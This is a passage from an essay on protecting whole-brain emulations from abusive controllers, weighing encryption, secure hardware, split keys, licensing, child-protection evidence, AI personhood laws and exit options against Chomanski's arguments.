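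The ability to restore an emulation from a backup could lead a controller to treat it better or worse. The controller might undo an injury, which is impossible for a human victim. But the controller might also feel freer to cause the injury, because the emulation will not remember it and nobody else will see any sign of it. Abbink and Herrmann's participants became nastier when victims could not tell what had happened, which suggests that this second effect matters.

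Because emulations can be copied, the share of them who suffer abuse could also be very different from the share of controllers who are abusive. Suppose that 990 controllers each run one emulation and treat it well, while ten others each run 1,000 copies and abuse them all. Only 1% of the controllers are abusive, but they abuse 10,000 of the 10,990 emulations, or 91%. A few kind controllers who each ran a million copies could shift the figure just as far in the other direction. Rates of abuse among human carers are a poor guide to how many emulations would be abused, because no parent or care worker can copy the people in their care.

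### What to expect

The people in these studies are closer to Chomanski's description of real people as mainly self-interested than to the people in either of his imaginary worlds. In GENIE 1, nobody would ever hit a care home resident, and in GENIE 2, hardly anyone would turn down a bonus for hurting an AI. In the studies, many people hold back from harm when they can see it, but they hold back less when they have more to gain and the victim can't leave or find out who is responsible.

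The evidence supports different expectations for cruelty and for exploitation. If controllers had to answer to outsiders about as much as parents, care homes and employers do, studies of humans suggest that between 1% and 17% of emulations would suffer abuse or serious neglect in a given year. The range is wide because the studies counted very different things, and much of the abuse they counted would not make a life worse than no life at all. Emulations that no outsider could reach would probably face a higher risk, but studies of humans don't show how much higher.

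Exploitation is easier to predict. A company that makes emulations to sell their unpaid labour will exploit nearly all of them, because its business depends on it. Only a law, a contract or an unusual owner could change this, and such an owner would have to keep turning down money that competitors would accept.

The widow's husband might at first have a risk of being abused near the bottom of the range, because she visits him and would notice if he changed, but his risk would probably rise once she died.

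## Could engineering take the power away?

The widow could worry less about the hosting company's character if the company could not read or change her husband's mind. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggested that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help protect emulations, alongside privacy rules and legal ownership of the hardware. The suggestion was brief, but engineers have built both technologies for ordinary computing, so we can work out roughly how they would affect a controller's powers.

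### Computing on data the host can't read

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file before working on it. A host that runs an emulation this way therefore has the whole mind in readable form. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

In a toy version, the widow picks a secret key, 1,009. To hide the number 3, she adds a random multiple of 10, such as 20, and a random multiple of the key, such as 5,045, and sends the host 5,068. She hides 2 the same way, sending 2 + 10 + 8,072 = 8,084. The host adds the two numbers and returns 13,152. She divides this by 1,009, which leaves a remainder of 35, and the last digit is the answer, 5. If the host multiplies instead, it returns 40,969,712. The remainder is then 276, and the last digit is the answer, 6. Programmers can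 build any computation out of additions and multiplications, including the equations for a neuron.

The random part grows with each multiplication. If the host multiplied by 8,084 once more, the random part would outgrow the key, and the widow would read 5 where the answer should end in 2. Real schemes use far larger numbers and shrink the random part at intervals without decrypting the data, but shrinking it takes a lot of computing.

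On ordinary processors, encrypted computation is typically a thousand to a million times slower than the same work on readable data. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a human emulation would need about 10^18 operations a second if simple model neurons are good enough, and 10^22 if modellers must reproduce each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail. The lower figure is about what the fastest scientific supercomputers can do. If encryption slowed such a machine by a factor of 10,000, the widow's husband would take about 27 years to live through a day.

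Special chips should narrow the gap, but even a tenfold slowdown would make an hour of the accountant's work cost about ten times as much to produce. Her company would lose customers to rivals who left their emulations unencrypted. A family might pay for the protection, but a business that sells emulated labour probably wouldn't.

#### Editing without reading

A host can change encrypted numbers without knowing what they are. In the toy example, it could add 5,068 to itself to double the hidden 3. If it knew that this number set the strength of a particular synapse, it could double that strength. Preventing this requires a further safeguard, such as a way for the host to prove that it ran only the agreed program. *On the Security of Practical and Complete Homomorphic Encrypted Computation* (Breuer and Bowen, 2016) describes a design for encrypted programs and proves that the operator can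 neither decipher the data nor alter a program to get an intended result. With this design, an operator could not make the emulation love its job, but could still damage it at random, which might be dreadful for it.

Engineers could also encrypt the husband's virtual home together with his brain. The host could then cut off his visitors but couldn't cause disasters inside the home. The husband could have a switch that ended his existence and that the host couldn't disable. This comes close to the dependable right to die that would limit how long an emulation could suffer, but the host could still start an older copy of the encrypted file.

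#### What encryption hides

Philosophers disagree about whether the encrypted program would be conscious. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that if digital computers can be conscious, encrypted versions of them can be too. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of the same encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being. If that argument is right, it applies to unencrypted emulations too, so it gives no special reason to leave an emulation unencrypted.

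Encryption also keeps out people who want to help. An inspector could not examine the emulation's brain for signs of pain, and a creator could not check whether the emulation was planning to hurt anyone. A thief could hide the suffering of a thousand stolen copies by encrypting them.

Somebody also has to hold the key, because the husband's words leave the computer encrypted. If the widow holds it and the host holds the data, neither can read his mind alone. But if she loses the key, he might go on living in his virtual home with nobody able to hear him.

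### Hardware that keeps its owner out

A faster alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. The enclave's data are readable inside the chip but encrypted everywhere else, so even the machine's administrators can't read them in memory. The enclave often slows computation by less than 10%.

The widow would need to confirm that the company was really using an enclave, which she could do from a distance by a procedure called remote attestation. When the enclave loads a program, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a number that would change if a single character were altered. The chip signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. The widow's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she agreed to. If both checks pass, her computer sends the key that unlocks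 her husband's data.

This requires the widow to trust the manufacturer, which could vouch for a chip that leaked everything. She would also have to trust the programmers, since a matching fingerprint shows that the program is the agreed one but not that it is free of mistakes. The host also has the chip in its own building, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail did so with less than $1,000 of equipment attached between the processor and its memory. The extracted secrets included attestation keys, which would let a dishonest host pass the widow's check without protecting her husband.

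As long as the chip stays secure, it can limit copying and rewinding, which encryption alone can't do. A thief who copies the data to another machine can't unlock it there. The chip can also keep a counter that only goes up, and the program can reject any saved version of the emulation with an old number. A controller who wanted to return the husband to this morning and try a better argument on him couldn't, because this morning's version would no longer start.

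A backup that controllers could not use to rewind an emulated person could not restore him after a fire either. Engineers could make an exception for emergencies, but whoever decided what counted as an emergency could then rewind him.

### Several keyholders and several hosts

The widow can split the key among several people instead of giving it to one. Suppose the key is 7. She takes a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 at each step, and gives 11 to her sister, 15 to a charity and 19 to a lawyer, telling each which step their number belongs to. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it starts, but one alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems do this with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key, and use curves when more than two holders have to agree. The holders never need to bring their shares together,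 since each can do part of the decryption separately.

To work out how many holders should have to agree, suppose there are five, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of betraying the emulation and a one-in-ten chance of losing their share.

| Shares needed to use the key | Chance that enough holders betray the emulation | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
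| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five holders is much safer than relying on one person, who would have a 10% chance of each failure. As with hosts, the advantage shrinks if the holders are not independent.

Splitting the key doesn't stop the host from switching off the computer, but running the emulation on several independent hosts helps with that. Copies that run separately will soon diverge, which the hosts can prevent by giving every copy the same inputs in the same order. If one copy then behaves differently from the rest, its host has made a mistake or tampered with it, so this arrangement also exposes editing. Running the emulation on five hosts costs five times as much as running it on one.

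A cheaper plan is for one host to run the emulation while the others store encrypted backups. Extra copies normally give thieves more targets, but an encrypted backup is of little use to a thief without three keyholders to unlock it. Some risk remains, because the thief could keep the file for decades and wait for somebody to break the encryption.

| Measure | Reading | Editing | Copying | Deleting or switching off |
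|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted computation | Prevents it while the key is safe | Can prevent purposeful changes, but not random damage | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |
| Secure hardware | Prevents it unless someone breaks the chip | Same | Stops copies from running elsewhere | Does not prevent it |
| Split keys, with encryption | Several holders would have to cooperate | Same, if changes need the key | Copies are unreadable without several holders | Does not prevent it |
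| Several independent hosts | Gives more people a chance to read | Exposes it if hosts compare results | Gives thieves more targets | Protects unless all the hosts fail |

### When the only supplier gives up

These measures mostly target people who want to do harm. An emulation might be in just as much danger from a company that runs out of money. Some blind people faced this problem when the one firm they depended on for their sight got into financial trouble.

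According to IEEE Spectrum's *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, more than 350 people received retinal implants from the company Second Sight. In its Argus II system, a camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor on the user's belt. The processor reduced the video to 60 points of light and dark, and electrodes produced those points on the retina. Terry Byland, who had an implant in each eye, said on Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that he could see people move their arms and could stay between the white lines when crossing a street.

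In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it was dropping the implant but would keep supporting them as before for years. By March 2020 it had run out of money. It laid off most of its staff and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves without telling users. One user, Ross Doerr, had been looking forward to a software upgrade. He called his therapist, who had just lost her job, and learned that he wouldn't get it. When his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan would be safe for him.

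Users could do little. The company still had some spare glasses and processors, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. When one man's processor shattered in November 2020, he found a refurbished one by appealing to the public, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. People whose implants failed could have them surgically removed or leave them in place and risk medical complications.

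The law gave users little help. American law doesn't require the maker of such a device to keep supplying it once it is unprofitable, as *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) explains. European law now requires six months' notice, but not continued supply. The paper reports that users had no assured support from 2020 until 2023, when limited help resumed after a merger.

Sandberg wrote about these users too. He pointed out that it is useless to insist on a company's duty to support its implants once it is bankrupt, because it no longer has the means. He proposed that contracts or laws should make the technical information available to others, and that implants should use open standards. He admitted that maintaining a complex device might still cost more than patients could afford.

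For an emulation, the equivalent would be a published file format, software that any host could run, and money set aside for computing time. Strangers still couldn't read its mind if the key stayed secret. But these measures are hard to combine with special hardware. If the husband's data would unlock only on one manufacturer's chip and the manufacturer closed, the chip's protection would keep out his rescuers as well as thieves. He would also be worse off than Doerr in one respect, because if nobody was running him, he couldn't complain to journalists as Doerr could after his supplier abandoned him.

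### Who builds the protection?

Chomanski replies to Sandberg that the same kinds of ordinary people would have to install and enforce any technical protection. If we could rely on them to put emulations first, he asks, why not assume that the creators would too?

This is a good objection to expecting companies to protect emulations voluntarily. Encryption that OpenMind could not undo would stop the company from reading Emma's thoughts and editing her beliefs, so the company would not want it. If OpenMind kept the key, the encryption would protect Emma from burglars but not from OpenMind.

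The objection is weaker when the creator wants to give up power. Nadia, who expects to mistreat her emulated chemist when money is short, could split the key among other people while she still means well. She then couldn't edit the chemist in a bad year, however selfish she had become. Mill could only promise not to use his legal powers over Harriet Taylor, but a creator with the right technology could remove some of their own powers. Doing so early can protect an emulation from later mistreatment, including by thieves and future owners who never agreed to anything.

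Chomanski also says that we can't expect any single person or organisation to put the emulations' wellbeing above its own interests. A key that needs three of five holders doesn't depend on any one of them being that good. It fails only if at least three go wrong together, which cuts the risk of betrayal from 10% to 0.9% on the invented figures above. Chomanski should welcome that, since his own account of vulnerability counts independent providers as an improvement. But the risk can't fall to zero, because somebody still has to make the chips, write the software, look after the key shares and pay for the electricity.

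Whoever controls the electricity can also exploit an emulation without reading or editing anything. The accountant's host could tell her to work for nothing or be switched off, and even the best encryption would not weaken that threat. She could safely refuse only if another host already had her backup, the keyholders were willing to unlock it, and the new host would run her on better terms.

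## Could law or competition keep controllers in check?

The accountant's host can make her work for nothing because nobody stops it and she has nowhere else to go. A law could stop the host, and a rival host could give her an alternative. Chomanski considers both and has much more faith in rivals than in laws.

### Between a ban and complete freedom

Chomanski opposes both letting creators do as they like and banning emulations. Complete freedom would give the worst people unchecked power over somebody else. A ban would give up whatever good emulations might bring, and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market.

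A ban on emulations could reduce the number of victims even if it created a black market. Suppose a legal industry would run 100,000 emulations and abuse 2,000 of them, while criminals under a ban would run 1,000 and abuse 900. The average emulation would be far worse off under the ban, but there would be fewer than half as many victims. Whether the ban is better depends on how much weight one gives to the 98,000 good lives it prevents. A ban would also be easiest to enforce early on, while a human emulation still needs a data centre.

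Chomanski doesn't discuss a temporary ban, which is close to what Bradley and Saad want when they ask developers to wait. A temporary ban would give up less than a permanent one, because brain scans can be stored and used to create emulations after the ban ends.

Between the two extremes, Chomanski says institutions should vet people before letting them create emulations, monitor how creators treat their emulations, and punish those who abuse them. All three are needed because vetting will miss some bad people and monitoring will miss some abuse.

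Chomanski objects that legislators, inspectors and judges are as self-interested as creators, and often as ignorant. If a company can bribe its inspector, somebody has to inspect the inspector, and the company can bribe that person too. He raises this problem of who guards the guardians against every public scheme he considers.

Inspectors who are careless or corrupt are a serious problem, but even imperfect inspectors can reduce abuse. If a company would abuse its emulation one time in ten, and an inspector would miss the abuse or take a bribe three times in ten, abuse would go unchecked three times in a hundred. The inspector needn't be a better person than the company's managers, as long as the two don't tend to fail together. They might if the company paid the inspector's salary, or if both answered to a government that wanted cheap labour.

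A guardian can also do harm directly. An inspector who can edit emulations is another controller, but one who can only look and report is much less dangerous. Chomanski's objection is therefore strongest against giving all the power to a single agency, and weakest against giving several people small, separate parts of it.

### Licensing creators

In 1980, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette argued that the state should license parents. We license drivers and doctors because they can badly hurt other people, their work takes competence, and we can test that competence fairly reliably. LaFollette thought all of this was true of parents too, and pointed out that agencies already screen people who want to adopt. Chomanski considers a similar licence for people who want to create emulations.

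He then borrows a reply from Christopher Freiman, who thinks good standards for parents may exist but politics would often keep officials from applying them. Many groups care how other people raise their children, so they would fight for control of the licences. Chomanski expects the same wherever there is money or prestige in making emulations. A large company might lobby for conditions that only it could meet, such as owning a certain kind of data centre, even if those conditions had nothing to do with how it treats emulations.

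Freiman's point applies to emulations at least as well as to children, since companies lobby better than parents do. But other objections to licensing parents don't apply to emulations. To enforce a licence for emulations, the state only has to keep a scan from running, whereas licensing parents would require it to prevent pregnancies or take babies from people who had them without permission. Mistaken refusals would also do less harm, since losing a product is less serious than losing the chance to have a family.

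Even a mediocre test could be useful. Of the genie's thousand men, ten would torture the child. A test that caught eight of the ten and wrongly failed a tenth of the others would pass 893 men, including two of the torturers. If only those men were licensed, the risk to each child would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. But either of those two could start thousands of copies of an emulation, so a licence would need to limit how many emulations its holder can run, and to bind anyone who buys or inherits them.

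### What happens when agencies protect children

Chomanski thinks there is real evidence on monitoring and punishment, because governments already do both on behalf of children. He says a number of studies found no effect of mandatory reporting or official investigations on children's wellbeing, and refers readers to Russell, Kerwin and Halverson's *Is child protective services effective?* (2018).

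Russell and colleagues used an agency's case records from July 2010 to June 2011. They compared families who faced similar risks but whose caseworkers had recommended different services. Among families with the same recommendation, they also compared those who had received services with those who had not. The agency was about as likely to confirm new maltreatment in one group as in the other. If services made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about four times in five.

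This evidence is about the help agencies offer families, and is of little use in judging whether investigating a family protects the child. The researchers also couldn't be sure that the families were alike, since a caseworker may notice something that never gets recorded.

#### Investigation

Newer studies address the second problem by comparing families whom an agency treated differently more or less by accident. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the threshold at which an agency investigates by default. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the following two months. Williams (2025), a critic of child protection agencies, quotes the researchers as finding that injuries fell by 6 percentage points and concluding that the benefit probably lasted only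 about 60 days, while a social worker could still visit unannounced.

Monitoring seems to work, but only while it continues. A social worker can't stay with a family for eighteen years, but if the law gave an inspector access to an emulation's host, the inspector could check the host's activity every hour for centuries at little expense.

Outsiders other than inspectors can also help expose abuse. In *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, Fitzpatrick, Benson and Bondurant used school calendars and the dates when children start school to show that educators report cases of child maltreatment that would otherwise go unnoticed. Clients and friends who regularly talk to an emulation could do the same for it.

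#### Removal

It is harder to say whether taking a child away helps. In Michigan, offices assign investigators in rotation, and some recommend foster care more readily than others, so whether a child in a borderline case goes into care depends partly on which investigator gets the case. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, Gross and Baron (2021) used these differences to study more than 200,000 investigations between 2008 and 2016. Foster care reduced the chance of a later allegation of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 25.5%, and raised maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations. They also found in *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?* that foster care led to fewer arrests and convictions in adulthood.

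Most of the gains in safety and schooling appeared three to five years after the removal, when most of the children were back home. Gross and Baron think the most likely explanation is that the parents had improved, because they had to satisfy a court before getting their children back.

In Sweden, removal from home led to the deaths of some children. For *Surviving Childhood*, Helénsdotter (2025) collected 21,597 court files from 2001 to 2019 and compared the decisions of stricter and more lenient judges, whom the courts also assign more or less in turn. Among children about whom judges might disagree, removal raised the risk of dying by the year they turned 19 by 6.8 percentage points. The risk for similar children who stayed at home was 1.8%. Most of the extra deaths were suicides that happened while the children were still in care. Helénsdotter also read case notes and official investigations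 of the unnatural deaths, and found that poor care, such as interrupted psychiatric treatment and inadequate supervision, had contributed to more than half of them.

Other results fall in between. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, by Bald, Chyn and colleagues, found that removing young children raised girls' test scores and had no detectable effect on boys. A 2020 review, *Outcomes following child welfare services*, found no robust evidence that contact with child welfare agencies makes children worse off.

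#### Does this change Chomanski's verdict?

Investigations protect children for a while, and removal can help or kill a child depending largely on what happens afterwards, so it is wrong to say they have no effect. But the studies support what he says about guardians. Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same risk at home.

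Guardians can also get better at their work. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County that let supervisors see a computer's estimate of the risk to the child. With the estimate, supervisors sent more of the children at highest risk into foster care, changed little for the rest, and later received fewer reports of maltreatment. The estimate gave supervisors more information, though it presumably didn't make them kinder, and this answers one half of Chomanski's complaint about officials.

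For emulations, the Swedish deaths are the most useful warning. An agency that seized an abused emulation and left it alone on an underfunded government server might do it more harm than its controller had done. Fines could also harm the emulations they were meant to protect, because a fine large enough to deter a hosting company could bankrupt it, and every emulation on its computers would then need a new host at once. The Michigan results may not apply to emulations, because those parents wanted their children back, while a company might find it cheaper to give up an emulation and start another.

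### Research ethics boards

John Basl pointed out that nobody oversees research on artificial consciousness to protect its subjects, as committees do for experiments on people and animals. He thinks researchers are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare without such oversight.

Chomanski finds little solid evidence that review boards would protect emulations. He cites Todd Zywicki, who is very critical of their record, and three other works that criticize the lack of workable criteria for judging it. A fair test would compare similar experiments with and without a board, but few experiments go without one because most universities, funders and journals require a review. Researchers can measure how long a board takes and how many changes it asks for, but not how many people it kept from harm, so boards might be doing a great deal of good that no one can show.

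A bigger problem for emulations is that boards cover so little. They concentrate on the plan for a study before it begins, but the worst of what OpenMind did to Emma came from adjustments it made along the way. The American federal rules define a human subject as a living individual, and an emulation might not count as one. The rules also apply mainly to research that the government funds or regulates. OpenMind could call Emma's tests product development, and once she was on the market no board would have authority over her customers.

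### Owning the machine

Sandberg proposed that an emulation should have legal protection or own its hardware, since the hardware is in a sense its body. The host could then repair the hardware but not sell it.

Owning her computer would not be enough to protect the accountant, because the company could run a second copy of her on its own computer. She would also need rights over the file, above all the right to decide whether anyone may start another copy from it. And the law would have to stop her creditors from repossessing her computer, as it stops them from taking a debtor's kidneys.

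Chomanski answers that imperfect people would have to enforce her legal title. Imperfect people enforce every title, and courts still protect most homeowners from strangers moving in. But judges and legislators have reasons to protect homeowners, who vote, sue and complain to newspapers.

Republican theorists would respond by making officials answerable to the public. Chomanski quotes Frank Lovett's account, in which citizens must have an effective chance to contest their representatives' decisions. Chomanski doubts that voters would use that chance on behalf of emulations. Most people know little about even basic politics, and finding out whether an official has protected an emulation inside a data centre would take a lot of work.

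However, a few determined people can contest a policy without most voters knowing about it. For example, a small charity documented the harm that tied visas did to domestic workers in Britain. Such a charity needs access to the victims and a court that will hear its case.

The law could also let emulations vote, but copying would make this dangerous. In a town with 50,000 voters, a company could win an election by starting 60,000 copies of one loyal employee the night before. If all the copies shared a single vote, 60,000 people who would soon be leading different lives would have almost no political influence. A waiting period for new copies might help, provided the law also limited copying.

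### Laws that already exclude emulations

In parts of the United States, an emulation could not own its hardware even if its creator wanted it to. Only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts or go to court in its own name. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures have considered or passed laws that deny AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

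Sponsors have talked about companies that might blame accidents on their software, and legislators in some states added AI to bills aimed mainly at rivers and other parts of nature. Nobody seems to have considered copied human brains, so whether the laws would cover them depends on the wording. The examples below come from Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), the summary of Tennessee's law in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026.

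| State | What cannot be a person | Does it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and nine other categories, including weather and plants | Probably, though a lawyer could argue about it |
| Tennessee | Artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine | Almost certainly |
| Ohio (bill) | Any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and works by computation | Yes |

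Utah's law leaves the most room for argument. Its definitions, in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 63G*, limit "human being" to members of the species Homo sapiens but leave "artificial intelligence" undefined. An emulation's lawyer could argue that a copied human mind isn't artificial, and that someone who can hold a conversation isn't an inanimate object. The state's lawyer would answer that the emulation is a program on a computer. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a court to strike down the law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

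Ohio's bill goes furthest. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all legal purposes and bars them from owning anything. Whatever an AI system earns would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so the accountant's company would have a statutory right to her wages. The bill requires owners to keep control of their systems and makes them liable for harm that the systems cause, but it doesn't cover harm to the systems themselves. It would also prevent the widow's husband from being legally recognised as her spouse.

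He would already have lost that status if the scan destroyed his brain, because American law treats someone whose brain has irreversibly stopped working as dead. His property would pass to his heirs, leaving him with nothing when he woke. He could guard against this by putting money in a trust before the scan. American states allow trusts for the care of pets, which aren't legal persons, so a trust for an emulation is plausible. In Ohio, though, the bill might give the trust's money to whoever operated him.

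By contrast, *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have passed laws declaring that embryos are people. The article compares embryos with AI because some people base an embryo's claim to personhood on what it could become. In those states, one of Balthasar's frozen embryos might have a stronger legal position than the emulation of an adult who had been a citizen for fifty years.

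The Regulatory Review's main complaint is that none of these laws expires or requires anyone to look at the science again. It suggests letting them lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. The review requirement suits emulations because the first convincing emulation of a mammal would be an obvious trigger.

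These laws still allow some kinds of protection. Animals aren't legal persons, yet cruelty to them is a crime, and Utah could likewise make it a crime to torture an emulation. The laws would be a bigger obstacle to Chomanski's proposal, because it depends on emulations being able to own money and sign contracts.

### Hiring protection

Chomanski's proposal relies on other people's greed. Emulations could earn money by doing valuable work, and they would presumably spend some of it on protection, which firms would set up to sell. A firm that protected its clients badly would lose them to competitors, and every neglected emulation would be a possible customer for another firm. Firms would therefore have a reason to look for abuse, and Chomanski suggests they might even find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use.

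He would also like emulations to be able to choose their citizenship. Governments would compete to treat them well in return for their taxes, under the slogan "no protection without taxation". Neither plan needs anyone to care about emulations. He calls both of them schematic, and they assume a good deal:

- The emulation can earn more than it costs to run, and keeps the difference.
- The law lets it own money, make contracts and change its citizenship.
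- It can contact an agency without its controller's permission.
- The agency can find out how the host treats it, and can make the host stop.
- It can leave and take all its data along.
- Agencies and governments want its custom, and don't act together against it.
- Nobody has edited out its wish to be safe or to leave.

Most of these describe an emulation that is already fairly free. The accountant doesn't keep her wages, and her company decides who she can talk to. An agency might still look for her, but it couldn't sell her anything until someone else forced the company to let her buy.

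#### Leaving a host means leaving with the data

Unlike a human worker, an emulation can quit and still be left behind, because it moves to a new host as a file, and computers move files by copying them. If an emulated accountant's company sends her file to a rival and keeps the original, one accountant wakes up free and another wakes up at the same desk as before. Both remember deciding to leave, but the company still controls the second.

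An emulation can fully leave its host only if the host hands over the emulation's file and proves that it has kept no copy. Sealed hardware that stops copies from running elsewhere would help, but only if the host had installed it before the emulation asked to leave. European data protection law already lets people demand some of their data in a portable form and, in certain cases, make companies erase it. But the law covers only living human beings, so it would not protect the emulation of someone who has died.

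Chomanski defines extreme vulnerability partly by the lack of any other provider, and then proposes more providers as the solution. But the accountant is stuck with one provider because it controls her data, and adding more providers wouldn't change that. This is the most damaging objection to his plan as he presents it.

#### Copying could leave emulations with nothing to spend

If Robin Hanson is right that cheap copying will push wages down to little more than running costs, emulations won't be able to afford protection. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tried to forecast a world in which emulations do most of the work. A typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human, and most would be short-lived copies started for a single task.

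Suppose an emulated accountant costs $1 an hour to run. Clients might pay $30 an hour at first, but new copies would soon bring the price down to just over $1. An emulation that earns $1.05 an hour and costs $1 to run can't afford an agency that charges 10 cents, and it can't offer a government much tax.

Requiring an emulation's consent before copying it would slow this down, but copies of one person who always agreed could supply the whole market. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that owners would mostly copy the most docile people. Hanson disagreed, but if Caplan is right, the emulations who most needed to change hosts would be the least likely to do so.

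The speed of emulations would also make them hard for regulators to protect. If an emulation ran at a thousand times human speed and an agency took a day to answer its complaint, the emulation would experience a wait of almost three years. To keep up, the agency would need emulations on its own staff, who would need protection too.

A law could make the scheme work by requiring every host to pay for protection. Running the accountant would then cost $1.10, and no law-abiding host could undercut the others by leaving her unprotected. But the law would work only where governments could enforce it, so it would depend on the fallible officials Chomanski hoped to do without. Hanson also expects copies of one person to form clans. If ten thousand copies of the accountant shared an agency, each could pay very little, and they would have good reason to care what happened to one another.

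#### Agencies might serve the other side

Protection agencies work for money, and controllers usually have more of it than emulations do. If the accountant can save $400 a year and her company makes $40,000 a year from her work, the company could pay a security firm far more to keep her captive than she could pay it to free her.

Agencies might also stop competing. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when rival agencies share a territory, clients move to the one that wins disputes, or the agencies agree on a common system of judges. Either way, the territory ends up with something like a single government. Tyler Cowen later added that agencies that cooperate well enough to settle disputes peacefully can also cooperate to fix prices and shut out newcomers.

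Caplan and Edward Stringham replied to Cowen that following a shared procedure for disputes is a different kind of cooperation from fixing prices. Every agency gains by following the procedure, so none has to be forced to. In a price-fixing ring, each member is tempted to undercut the others and win their customers.

For emulations, the main danger of collusion is that hosts would agree to return runaways. Any host that broke the agreement would gain a cheap worker, so Caplan and Stringham's reply partly applies here too. American slave owners could not rely on northerners to return people who had escaped, so they turned to federal law to require it. This suggests that such an agreement is hard to maintain without a government's help, and that owners will ask for that help.

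#### Creators choose first

Chomanski himself objects in a footnote that governments might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research on emulations, and he isn't sure how anyone could prevent it.

Whether competition between governments raises or lowers standards depends on who chooses the jurisdiction. A government will offer safety to attract emulations, but cheap electricity and few inspections to attract their makers. The maker always chooses first, because the emulation doesn't exist yet. Once it does, the government the maker picked decides whether it may leave, and letting emulations leave freely would make that government somewhat less attractive to makers.

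A safe country might not want to admit emulations, because if anyone could become a citizen by arriving over the internet, a million copies of one person could arrive overnight.

Countries that buy emulated labour have some influence over controllers. The United States already bans imports of goods made with forced labour, and a similar rule could bar companies from selling the work of emulations that were not free to leave. The rule would have to cover services as well as goods, because an emulated accountant's work would cross the border as data and customs officers would never see it.

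### The republican case for exit

The best defence of Chomanski's general idea comes from the political theorist Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017), which is not about emulations. Taylor argues that republicans, who object to domination, have relied too much on giving people a say and too little on helping them leave. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a worker can quit in the morning and start an equally good job in the afternoon. Her employer therefore has almost no power over her, and she doesn't need to contest his decisions or hope that he is kind.

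Taylor knows that real markets are not like this. He wants the state to make leaving affordable, for instance by paying people an income that doesn't depend on a job and helping with moving costs. He applies the same reasoning to marriages and places of residence.

A public host of last resort that promised to take any emulation that asked to leave would be better for emulations than competition alone. It could be quite cheap, because running an emulation at a tenth of normal speed costs about a tenth as much. Storing a paused emulation costs almost nothing, though it would be at the mercy of whoever held the file until someone restarted it. If the accountant could rely on that promise, she could refuse to work for nothing, and her company would have to offer terms that she preferred to a slow but secure life elsewhere.

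Companies could abuse this arrangement by leaving the public to support thousands of worn-out emulations. Requiring a deposit for each emulation would discourage this. If a modest life costs $5,000 a year and safe investments return 3% after inflation, a deposit of about $167,000 would support one emulation indefinitely. A company that wanted a thousand copies would have to deposit $167 million, which would also slow the mass copying that Hanson expects to ruin wages.

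Chomanski could fairly object that the officials who looked after the deposits and ran the public host would be fallible. But their duties would be narrow and easy for outsiders to check. They wouldn't have to judge who was fit to be a creator, or whether an emulation was happy. If the public host turned out badly, emulations could choose a private one, so competition would protect them from the government as well as from companies.

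### What has to exist first

Firms that sell protection can't protect the first emulation, because none will have set up to serve customers who don't exist yet. A public body, a charity or a family would have to do it. Other safeguards also need to be in place before the emulation starts running. After that, its controllers have something to lose from every new protection, and they may be able to reset it when it complains.

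Some arrangements should therefore be in place before anyone starts an emulation:

- A law that makes abusing it a crime, and that lets it own property and go to court, or lets a trustee do so on its behalf.
- A second host, independent of the creator, that has agreed to take it and has tested that it can run the file.
- A way for the first host to prove that it has kept no copy.
- An outside monitor whom the emulation can contact at any time, and who can't edit it.
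- Enough money, out of the creator's reach, to keep it running if the creator fails.
- A limit on copies that binds every later owner.

Voting rights, taxes and a choice between many agencies could come later, because a country can fix mistakes in those while the emulations are safe. A careful creator could arrange most of the list privately. The widow might find the second host, hire the monitor and put the money in trust. But only a legislature could make it a crime to torture her husband.

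## What about emulations of animals?

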